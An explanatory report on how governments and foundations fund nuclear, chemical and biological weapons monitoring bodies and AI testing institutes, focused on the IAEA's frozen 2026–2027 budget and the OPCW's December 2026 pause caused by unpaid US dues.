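# Government and philanthropic funding for nuclear non-proliferation and for monitoring AI and biotechnology risks

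## Monitoring bodies and how their budgets are set

Governments and private foundations fund a small number of monitoring bodies, which gather and check information about dangerous technologies through inspection, testing or surveillance. The older bodies grew out of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear ones support non-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials and knowledge needed to make them. The newer bodies deal with emerging disruptive technologies, here AI and biotechnology, which governments expect to change security faster than existing rules can adapt. Since 2023, governments have set up AI testing institutes, while several of the older bodies have faced flat budgets or unpaid dues. This raises the question of whether priorities have shifted and whether money has moved from the older bodies to the newer ones.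 To answer it, the budget figures must first be made comparable, because these bodies are funded in different ways and publish different kinds of figures.

### The main bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has 180 member states. It uses inspections and accounting, together called safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power reactors and cancer treatment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997.

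The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, but it has an Implementation Support Unit inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The unit started with three staff. BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023) records that it gained a fourth after a decision in 2022. The unit helps states prepare their reports under the convention and runs a database of requests for and offers of assistance (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2024). It collects information but has no mandate to check it.

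Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, the US nuclear non-proliferation account, is a line in the federal budget rather than an organisation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads, uses it to fund work such as securing nuclear material abroad and developing detection technology.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's centre for AI model evaluation, or testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as unclassified evaluations of national security risks, alongside voluntary agreements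 with developers. The British AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar testing within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### Dues and voluntary money for treaty bodies

The IAEA and the OPCW are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is the share of the budget that a member state must pay, and the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) describes it as a legal obligation that a country accepts on joining. A voluntary contribution, also called extrabudgetary funding, is money a state gives beyond that share, often for a purpose it chooses. Assessed shares follow the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The UN General Assembly resets that scale every three years according to capacity to pay, and the current scale sets the United States' share at 22% and China's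 at 20%.

IAEA members negotiate a budget every two years and then adjust the second year's figure, mostly for inflation. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023) describes the sequence. The Director General submits a draft early in the year before the two-year period begins. A working group, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, negotiates over the draft. A budget committee meets in May, the Board of Governors makes its recommendation in June, and the General Conference of all members makes the final decision. Members usually disagree most about the balance between promoting nuclear technology and the work on safeguards, safety and security. Under the IAEA's Statute, budget decisions in both the Board and the Conference need a two-thirds majority of those voting. If the Conference rejects the Board's estimates, it has to send them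 back to the Board because it cannot write its own.

The OPCW's procedure is much the same. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat drafts the budget, a 41-member Executive Council reviews it, and the Conference of all member states adopts it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority after a 24-hour delay. When the OPCW (2025) adopted its budget for 2026–2027, it set the number of chemical industry inspections for each year in the same decision. The biological weapons unit is in a weaker position. Its member states pay for it through assessed contributions, with no UN funding, and it can continue only if each Review Conference, normally held every five years, renews it.

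Two formulas recur in these negotiations: zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with inflation, and zero nominal growth, under which the cash figure stays the same and inflation reduces what it buys. John Carlson and John Tilemann traced both to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest, mainly Western, contributors, in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026). The group began to impose zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s, regardless of each agency's role, and later moved to zero nominal growth.

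An adopted budget may not be fully funded, because neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can force a member to pay its arrears, the assessed contributions that are due and unpaid. A member loses its vote once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two years, although the other members may let it vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Under the IAEA's guidelines on contributions, a state can regain its vote without clearing its arrears in full, either by paying enough to bring them below the two-year limit, along with any advance it owes to the reserve fund, or by agreeing to a payment plan of up to ten years. Carlson and Tilemann call the loss of the vote the only sanction available, though they think it has so far deterred prolonged default.

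The sanction does not apply to a large contributor that pays several months late every year, as the United States has long done with some of its dues. The Congressional Research Service traces this practice to withholdings under President Reagan in the 1980s, after which the State Department began paying certain assessments up to a year late. Differing budget years add to the delay, because IAEA and OPCW dues are for a year that starts in January, while the US fiscal year starts in October.

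Until members pay their dues, the body draws on a reserve, which both organisations call the Working Capital Fund. When the reserve runs out, it has to stop work. The OPCW's head told her staff to expect this in December 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Money that arrives after the year has ended cannot bring back a cancelled inspection. The OPCW's accounts record it as a "cash surplus", a term the OPCW warns can mislead, because most such surpluses have come from dues that members paid too late for it to use.

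Each donor decides whether and when to give voluntary money. A donor that gives nothing owes nothing, and the activity does not happen. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) labels such activities "unfunded", and they make up about a quarter of what the agency presents as its total resources for 2026. Safeguards inspections have some protection because the IAEA must pay for them from its regular budget, and voluntary money can go only to supporting work such as research and training. Nuclear security, the protection of material against theft and sabotage, has less protection. When the IAEA expanded that work in 2002, it considered four ways to pay for it, two of them mandatory, and chose a voluntary fund with no target for each state's contribution.

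Carlson and Tilemann object that this arrangement can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities, though some donors would see that as an advantage. The two also point out in The Korea Times that governments that insisted on small regular budgets were willing to pay extra for the programmes they considered vital.

### National appropriations

The US non-proliferation account and CAISI depend on the yearly federal budget. The president's budget request proposes funding and a congressional authorisation permits it, but only an appropriation by Congress provides the money. If Congress has not passed the appropriation by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level.

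The executive branch still has a good deal of discretion after that, because Congress often appropriates a lump sum and lets the department divide it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021), the State Department decides the OPCW's voluntary US funding this way. Congress can also rescind, or take back, money it has already appropriated. In July 2025, at the president's proposal, it rescinded money from several accounts that support UN bodies.

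The United States pays its dues to the treaty bodies from a State Department account called Contributions to International Organizations, which Congress must also fund every year. The US assessed contribution is the largest at both the IAEA and the OPCW. Although it is a legal obligation, it depends on that annual funding, and an administration can be slow to pay.

In Britain, the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, and Parliament approves the money each year. The department responsible for the AI institute decides how much the institute gets.

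When a government gives a national body such as CAISI less money than it hoped for, the body hires fewer people or tests fewer systems. The shortfall does not appear in anyone's accounts as a debt, so it is harder to see than a missed payment to a treaty body, which creates arrears.

### Foundation grants

Private foundations mostly fund non-profits and university researchers. Trustees or programme staff choose the grants on their own timetable, and a typical grant runs for one to three years. If a foundation does not renew a grant, the grantee has no legal claim and must find another donor or lay off staff. Foundations and the organisations they fund can also change direction much faster than 180 governments can. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that first became known for its work on nuclear security, now has a programme on risks where AI and biology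 overlap, described on its *AI & Tech* page.

Private donors also occasionally fund the treaty bodies. The IAEA accepts extrabudgetary contributions from donors other than states, and NTI helped pay for the agency's reserve of low-enriched uranium, which exists to supply countries that cannot buy reactor fuel on the market.

### Four rules for comparing budgets

A monitoring body's official budget can be larger than the amount its members have paid. If members owe 100 million euros for the year and have paid 75 million by December, the budget is still 100 million, but the body has only the 75 million and its reserve to spend. The budget can even rise while payments fall. IAEA members raised the agency's 2023 budget in a special session to offset part of an unusual burst of inflation, yet the IAEA says it had cash flow problems that same year.

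A budget's real value, meaning what it buys in the prices of an earlier year, is the cash amount divided by (1 + *i*)^*n*, where *i* is the yearly rate of inflation and *n* the number of years. If a budget stays at 100 million while prices rise by 4% a year, after two years it buys what 92.5 million bought at the start. This is why the EU, commenting on the IAEA's 2027 budget, said that consecutive zero nominal growth budgets "entail real cuts". The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, noted that the same budget had originally been meant to keep pace with inflation. Exchange rates can also make comparisons misleading. The OPCW budgets in euros, so the American contribution can rise or fall in dollars with no change in the budget.

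Budget requests are best compared with earlier requests, and enacted sums with earlier enacted sums. If a programme received 80 million dollars last year, the president requests 60 million this year and Congress provides 90 million, a headline based on the request would report a 25% cut, even though the programme's funding grew by 12.5%. The difference between the two matters most when a president proposes deep cuts that Congress may not accept. Rescissions complicate the comparison further because they can reduce a sum months after Congress enacts it.

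Monitoring funds should be counted separately from an agency's total budget, because the total can grow while monitoring funds stay the same. For example, a budget could rise from 100 million to 110 million euros while inspectors still get 40 million, because the whole increase went to cancer clinics. Nuclear verification is one of six programmes at the IAEA and takes about two fifths of the operating budget. Monitoring spending is easier to identify at the OPCW, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a separate budget chapter for verification costs. It is harder to identify at CAISI, because the centre also works on guidelines and industry standards.

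### What counts as a shift in priorities

People who say that priorities have shifted from nuclear weapons to AI may mean that a body's level of funding has changed, that its share of some larger total has changed, or that a funder has made a transfer, taking money from one purpose to pay for another. Changes in level are best measured in real terms.

It is easy to confuse a change in the level of spending, a change in its share of the total, and a transfer of money. Suppose a government spends 100 million on nuclear inspection and 10 million on AI testing, and a few years later spends 100 million and 30 million. Nuclear spending has not changed in cash terms and no money has been transferred, but its share has dropped from 91% to 77%. Shares are also bound to move when one of the bodies is new, because a body that starts from zero gains share with its first budget. Shares also depend heavily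 on what the analyst includes in the total.

The claim that money was transferred is the strongest of the claims and needs the strongest evidence, ideally a document that names both where the money came from and where it went. In November 2025, for example, the OPCW moved part of its 2023 surplus into one fund for physical and computer security and another for its mission in Syria, and the decision lists every sum. Such a document is less likely to exist for transfers between the older and newer bodies. Congress funds treaty dues, the non-proliferation account and CAISI in three different appropriations bills, so a cut in one does not by itself free money for another, though pressure on total spending may connect them loosely. Evidence of a transfer is more likely to be found at a single foundation with a fixed yearly budget, where a new programme often displaces an old one.

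Staff numbers and legal powers are also signs of attention. Percentage changes in staff mean little in small offices; the biological weapons unit grew by a third when it hired one person. Legal powers matter more than staff numbers, because they affect what kind of oversight the same sum of money buys. The IAEA's Statute provides for inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material, within the terms of each state's agreement. CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, sees unreleased AI models because their developers agree to show them.

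Leadership and the freedom to publish are further signs, though they can be hard to read. The OPCW's Director-General serves a four-year term, and neither the head nor the staff may take instructions from any government. CAISI has no such protections. It lost two directors in 2026 and had no permanent one by November. That month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that its findings will be softened to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, although it kept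 testing models internally. This looks like a downgrade, but it may equally mean that the government had begun to take the risks more seriously and was less willing to discuss them in public, since the officials behind the change wanted security to count for more in the testing of AI models.

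## The International Atomic Energy Agency's flat budget

The IAEA has the largest budget of the treaty bodies, so it is the first place to look for a change in what governments will pay for nuclear monitoring. Its regular budget, which members fund through assessed contributions, is €442.1 million for 2026, unchanged in cash terms from 2025. Members have stopped raising the budget in line with prices. The two largest contributors also pay so late that the agency has come close to running out of cash.

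### The 2026–2027 budget

Of the €442.1 million, €436.1 million covers operations and €6.0 million goes to large investments such as computer systems and laboratories. The IAEA divides the operating budget among six programmes. The table compares the 2026 figures with the 2025 figures from the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024).

| € million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 47.7 |
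| Nuclear techniques for development and environmental protection | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| **Operating budget** | **435.8** | **436.1** |
| Investment | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| **Regular budget** | **442.1** | **442.1** |

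Nuclear verification, the programme that pays for safeguards, gets 39% of the operating budget in both years. The only changes are €0.3 million less for investment and €0.3 million more for administration. Members otherwise froze all funding, including for inspections, cancer treatment and reactor advice.

The agency plans much more work than this budget covers. For 2026 it lists €159.4 million of operating work and €28.2 million of investment as unfunded, or dependent on donors. It also runs a €129.1 million technical cooperation programme, which helps countries apply nuclear techniques in fields such as medicine and farming. Together with the budget, these amounts make up the €758.9 million that the agency presents as its total resources for 2026, though nobody is obliged to provide a large part of it.

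The agency usually receives less than it plans for. Its planned total for 2025 was €757.5 million, while its revenue that year was €708.2 million, down from €724.1 million in 2024, according to the Group of 77. The planned total and the revenue follow different accounting rules, so the gap between them only roughly measures the shortfall. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the 2025 revenue, or about €246 million. They fell by 5.1% from 2024, which accounts for most of the fall in revenue.

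### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

For 2025, members still accepted zero real growth, and the regular budget rose by 2.2%, or €9.5 million. Since its 2020–2021 budget, the agency has calculated such increases by adding a correction to a forecast of long-term euro-area inflation from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For 2025, the forecast was 2.1% and the correction was 0.1 percentage points.

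The draft budget for 2026–2027 also proposed zero real growth, this time with a price adjustment of 3.8% a year. In the negotiations of 2025, members agreed to drop the adjustment and keep the cash figure where it was. The IAEA puts the reduction at €51.0 million over the two years. If *B* is the budget and *i* the yearly price adjustment, the sum is

loss = *B* × *i* + *B* × [(1 + *i*)² − 1]

The agency's shortfall in the first year is €16.8 million, or 3.8% of €442.1 million. By the second year, there have been two price rises totaling 7.74%, so the shortfall grows to €34.2 million.

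| € million | With the price adjustment | As agreed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 458.9 | 442.1 | 16.8 |
| 2027 | 476.3 | 442.1 | 34.2 |
| Both years | 935.2 | 884.2 | 51.0 |

The €51.0 million is the total extra money that members would have paid over two years if the budget had risen with expected prices. It is not a cut in cash or a yearly loss. At those prices, €442.1 million in 2027 would buy what €410 million bought in 2025, and the €171.4 million for verification would buy what €159 million bought.

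These figures depend heavily on the 3.8%, which the agency fixed in advance. If prices rose by only 2% a year, the European Central Bank's target, the same calculation would give a loss of about €27 million. The agency's own costs may rise faster or slower than consumer prices, since staff costs make up 74% of its operating budget.

Even zero real growth can leave less money for the agency's programmes when some costs rise faster than the budget formula allows. In 2025 the agency expected to pay about €4.8 million more for energy, and Rafael Grossi, its Director General, decided that all the programmes would absorb the increase through savings. The agency also pays for its retired staff's health insurance from each year's regular budget. It has set no money aside for this long-term liability, which was €360.9 million at the end of 2022.

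The freeze is likely to last through 2027. In May 2026 members considered a budget update for 2027 that again left out the price adjustment. The Group of 77 insisted that this set no precedent against the formula. The EU warned that repeated zero nominal growth "will not be sustainable over time", but agreed to support the update for the sake of consensus.

### The growing work of inspection

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, said the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still increasing. Grossi called the amount of material a record in his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget.

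Some of this growth comes from countries that already have nuclear power. Spent fuel normally stays under safeguards after it leaves the reactor, so each year of ordinary operation adds to the stock that inspectors have to account for. New plants add costs. The agency's investment plan for 2025 included €1.4 million to develop and carry out safeguards at one Japanese plant, J-MOX, for making reactor fuel that contains plutonium. The agency is also in talks with states that plan nuclear-powered naval vessels, which need special arrangements under those states' safeguards agreements. Grossi told the agency's General Conference in September that world nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

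However, costs do not have to rise in step with the amount of material. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the agency's safeguards report for 2025, notes that the agency has reached a "broader conclusion" for 75 states. This means it has found that all nuclear material in those states remains in peaceful use, so it can rely less on routine inspections there. Another 63 states have the necessary agreements in force, but the agency has not finished evaluating them. If more of them qualify, the agency can move inspectors to places that need them more.

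A growing workload is hard to cover with a budget frozen at €171.4 million. Voluntary support can ease the strain, and the European Union gives the safeguards system money and in-kind help. But donors can stop giving, and the agency would still be legally required to carry out inspections.

The most serious gap in the agency's monitoring is in Iran, and money did not cause it. The agency lost access to the Iranian nuclear facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. It stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of renewed conflict, and resumed only with a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant shortly before its Board met in June. Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where nuclear material is, and had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026).

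This uranium is enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons need. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Calls on Iran to Allow Inspections to Resume* reports that, by the agency's measure, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

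A bigger budget would not have given inspectors access to those sites. Losing access may even have lowered the agency's costs for a time by reducing the number of inspections. A settlement would raise costs, because Grossi has offered to verify any agreement with Iran, and finding and measuring material that nobody has checked since June 2025 would be a large job. Unless members paid more, this work would compete for funds with inspections elsewhere.

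### Restraint and voluntary money

The Geneva Group, the alliance of large contributors behind both zero-growth formulas, dates from the 1960s. Carlson and Tilemann recount in The Korea Times that international organisations were then gaining members quickly, and the main Western contributors began to consult one another on how to limit the cost. Every IAEA member has a vote in the General Conference, but the United States and China alone owe 45% of the budget, so most members could vote for more spending and pay very little of it. A zero-growth rule protects the large contributors from this without requiring them to contest each programme.

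Governments can also argue that a tight budget makes the agency look for savings it would otherwise ignore, and there is some evidence for this. While preparing its 2024–2025 budget, the IAEA found about €6.8 million in savings. It cut the equivalent of 27.9 full-time support posts, mostly by automating and combining administrative tasks, and created 10.1 professional posts to meet growing demand. It had already cut 29.6 posts in the previous two years.

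Grossi has shown some sympathy for the large contributors. At the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, he described the Geneva Group as the top ten contributors and said that they "agree in private with much of what the United States says". He did not find it "illogical" that Washington withheld or delayed money from an institution whose direction it disliked, but he added that states had an obligation to pay their dues. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reported the remarks, which were about the United Nations as a whole. Grossi was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General, so he had a reason not to antagonise Washington.

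However, the agency identified only €4.4 million in savings for 2026–2027, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million it gave up when members dropped the price adjustment. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) reports that the agency used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, up from 98.2% the year before. This does not prove that the agency spent the money well, but it does mean that there was almost no unused money to draw on.

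Carlson and Tilemann call zero growth a blunt instrument and want the Geneva Group to treat agencies differently as their tasks change. Zero growth may be a reasonable limit on administrative costs, but it is harder to defend for inspections that the agency is legally required to carry out and whose number depends largely on how much nuclear material other countries hold.

When voluntary money makes up the difference, large contributors have more control over how their money is spent but bring in less money from other members. Suppose a country pays 20% of the regular budget. If members raise that budget by €10 million, the country pays €2 million, the others pay €8 million, and all of them decide together how to use it. If the country instead blocks the increase and gives €2 million to a project of its own choice, it controls all of its money, but the agency has €8 million less. A government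 that cares about one programme above all may well prefer the second arrangement, although it leaves the agency as a whole worse off.

The Group of 77 warned in May 2026 that relying too much on voluntary funds could harm the agency's independence as well as its effectiveness. The group has an interest in this, because it wants more regular-budget money for technical cooperation, which benefits its members. But the EU, whose members are mostly donors, makes a similar complaint about funding for nuclear security. Both are probably right that voluntary funds are a poor substitute for a regular budget, since these funds fell in 2025, the same year that late payments left the agency short of cash.

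### Late payments by the United States and China

The IAEA's financial regulations require members to pay their dues in full by the first day of the financial year or within 30 days of receiving the agency's request, whichever is later. Many pay months late. In 2023 the delays caused a cash shortage that the agency described as far more acute than any it had faced before. Grossi told the Board that he did not know whether he would be able to "open the shop in one month". World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that 44% of members were then in arrears, including the major donors. Members responded, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

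The problem returned in November 2025, when Grossi told the Board of a "serious liquidity situation". All EU member states had paid in full by then, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By May 2026, unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached €124.2 million, about 28% of the 2025 budget. The EU called the increase unprecedented.

In June 2026 Grossi said that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August and warned that, without significant payments soon, it would be unable to meet its legal obligations. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) records that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid. Earlier warnings had come late in the year, when only a few weeks' spending was at stake, but this one came with more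 than half the year left.

This is because the United States and China, which have the two largest shares, together owe 45% of the regular budget, or about €199 million. Carlson and Tilemann put the amount at roughly $250 million. A summary that The Korea Times printed above their article wrongly gives that sum as the agency's whole annual budget. If every other member paid on 1 January, these two paid nothing, and the agency spent at an even rate, the money would run out in the second half of July.

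The agency's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, cannot cover a gap of that size. The agency has proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports this and expects members to discuss the details in 2027. But the larger reserve would cover only one month of spending, and members would have to pay for the increase. It would help with many small payment delays, but much less with a long delay by a country that owes a fifth or more of the budget.

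The agency kept working past mid-August and held its General Conference in September as planned, so either some money had arrived or it had put off some spending. Carlson and Tilemann, writing that month, described the American and Chinese delays as ongoing and called on the major contributors to resume paying in full and on time. They did not say how much each country still owed.

They also described the delays as "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the agency's programmes. Late payment could have that effect, since a country that controls when the agency runs out of money can put pressure on it. But they cite no programme that the agency changed to get paid. Tilemann served as chief of staff to two of Grossi's predecessors, so he is not a neutral observer of the agency's finances.

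Inspectors lose the money whatever the reason, but the delays look more like part of a general approach to international organisations than a sign that either country has lost interest in nuclear monitoring, because both were also late with the UN's general budget. At the start of July 2026, the United States owed that budget about $2 billion, including dues from past years, and China owed about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). The UN's budget chief said that China usually pays in instalments. The United States has also withheld dues from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

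### The nuclear test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, has the same problem with American payments. It runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and states that have signed the treaty pay for it through assessed contributions. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 2007 the CTBTO's yearly budget was about $100 million, and the American share was nearly a quarter. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had run up $38 million in unpaid dues since 2002 and had just lost its vote, and that officials feared they could not complete the network without the money. By the end of 2025, the United States had paid only part of that year's dues, while China had paid in full, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025). The CTBTO's *Status of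 Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 23 August and 27, including China, that had paid in part. The United States is on neither list.

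## The chemical weapons inspectorate and the unpaid US dues of 2026

The IAEA kept working through the late payments of 2026, but the OPCW, whose budget is less than a fifth as large, ran out of money for some of its work. In November its head told every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, mainly because the United States had reportedly paid only about a fifth of its dues for the year.

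### A small budget with two large payers

The OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Since then it has concentrated on preventing such weapons from returning. It inspects chemical plants and sends teams to countries where someone may have used or hidden chemical weapons. Members approved the following spending in November 2025:

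| € million | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| International cooperation, administration and other costs | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| Fund for physical and computer security | 1.8 | – |
| Fund for the Syria mission | 0.4 | – |
| **Total** | **82.9** | **82.0** |
| Planned industry inspections | 210 | 241 |

Assessed contributions provide €80.0 million of the 2026 total. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) puts the American share at €17.6 million and China's at €16.2 million. Japan has the next largest share, at €5.6 million, and the smallest contributors owe €800 each. The OPCW aims to keep €8 million to €9 million in its reserve, which is about half of the American share and enough for five or six weeks of spending.

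The budget was already tight. In 2021 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told members that the OPCW could not maintain its programmes under zero nominal growth after a decade of inflation. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of that year's conference, quotes him as welcoming a limited use of zero real growth for 2022–2023. Members had also paid late before. The OPCW (2024) attributes its €6.9 million surplus for 2022 mainly to dues that members paid after the year had ended. When members adopted the 2026 budget, 32 of them were in arrears.

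### From the July warning to the December pause

In July 2026 the OPCW's independent financial advisers described its position as "precarious". They warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections as early as mid-August, which they called an "unprecedented circumstance". Gregory Koblentz, a chemical and biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, cited their warning in a September letter to Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The letter, which eighteen other experts also signed, called on the United States to pay its 2026 contribution. According to the letter, the OPCW had not yet received any of that money. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reprints the letter in full.

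Some of the money seems to have arrived soon afterwards. On 13 October The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, and Koblentz gave Reuters the same figure. Neither source is the OPCW, so the percentage is less certain than the size of the bill. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a summary of the Post's report by the Russian news agency Prime, gives those dues as about $90 million, but this is roughly the OPCW's whole budget.

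Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, became Director-General in July. On Friday 20 November she emailed her staff that the problem had become "particularly acute" in recent weeks because the largest payer had not paid in full, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The following Monday she told the annual conference of member states that about €20 million, roughly 25% of the budget, was unpaid. She also said that the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (TASS, 2026) quotes her as saying that the pause would allow the secretariat to review its plans for 2027.

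The timing roughly fits the figures. If the OPCW spends at an even rate, three quarters of its budget lasts until the end of September, and €8 million covers another 35 days, to early November. Dallafior wrote to her staff about two weeks later. The OPCW may have gained those two weeks by postponing work, as its advisers had expected.

### How much of the gap is American

The US arrears explain about two thirds of the shortfall:

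US arrears ≈ 80% × €17 million = €13.6 million

total shortfall ≈ 25% × €83 million ≈ €21 million

American part ≈ 13.6 ÷ 21 ≈ 65%

Unpaid American dues make up 70% of the shortfall, based on the exact American share of €17.6 million and Dallafior's figure of €20 million for the shortfall. However, the 20% payment is an October figure and the shortfall dates from November, so the American part is smaller if the United States paid more in between. It had not paid everything, because Dallafior was still waiting for the rest on 20 November.

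Other members owed the remaining €6 million to €7 million. The OPCW has coped with late payments of about this size before, and its reserve could have covered these, but not the American arrears as well. The United States is therefore responsible for only part of the shortfall, but for nearly all of what the reserve could not cover.

### Syria and the other missions

The pause comes at a bad time for the work in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the country's declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors could not fully investigate what he had kept until his government fell in December 2024.

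Syria's new government has been far more cooperative. It has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and access to witnesses and sites that inspectors could not previously enter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In May 2026 an OPCW team confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared weapons. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. By late September Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found. Inspectors were still making discoveries in early November, when a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

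A delay leaves the remaining weapons in a country that is still unstable. In February, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Assad loyalists are regrouping* that the former president's supporters were reorganising and rearming, making another chemical attack more likely. Destroying weapons since the discoveries in May has presumably reduced the danger, but inspectors do not know how many are left.

Unpaid dues can stop this work because even missions funded by donors depend on staff and support services that the regular budget pays for. Members decided that voluntary contributions should be the main source of money for the work, and the OPCW set aside only €438,498 for the Syria fund in 2026. But Dallafior's email extended the pause to activities "partly funded through voluntary contributions", including deployments to Syria.

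On the day of Dallafior's email, the OPCW announced that Germany had given €1.4 million for its work in Syria (Hadawe, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*, 2026). Spain gave €350,000 that month. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) notes that both gifts went to trust funds reserved for purposes such as Syria and training, so they do not fill the gap in the OPCW's general budget.

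If the other members had covered the American arrears in proportion to their dues, each would have paid about 23% more. Germany's share would have been about €1.0 million and Spain's about €350,000. Both countries gave at least that much, but in a form that could not be used to cover the arrears.

The shortage also threatens work outside Syria. OPCW teams have visited Ukraine several times to help investigate chemical attacks, and FDD (2025) reported that their findings confirmed Russia's continued use of riot control agents, which the convention bans in warfare. According to the September letter, almost 14,000 incidents have been reported there since 2022, and new missions are possible concerning Sudan and the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand. El Balad reports that the OPCW may be unable to respond to new emergencies and could suspend its activities from 1 January 2027 if the money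 does not arrive.

### The State Department's reasons and its critics

The State Department told The Washington Post that it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can manage American taxpayers' money responsibly. According to Prime's summary, the department said it supports the OPCW's mission but wants the organisation to be as efficient and effective as possible within its budget.

The United States pays 22% of the OPCW's budget but has one vote among 193 members, so it has some reason to use its money as leverage. But it had endorsed this same budget a year earlier. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the US delegation backed zero nominal growth and said that the budget "advances the OPCW's core mission". It objected only to a passage urging the Director-General to consider gender balance in hiring, and said it would not support any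 future budget with similar language. It did not complain of waste or threaten to withhold dues. In its reported comment to the Post, the State Department did not name any reform that would lead it to pay, so it is hard to see how the OPCW could satisfy it.

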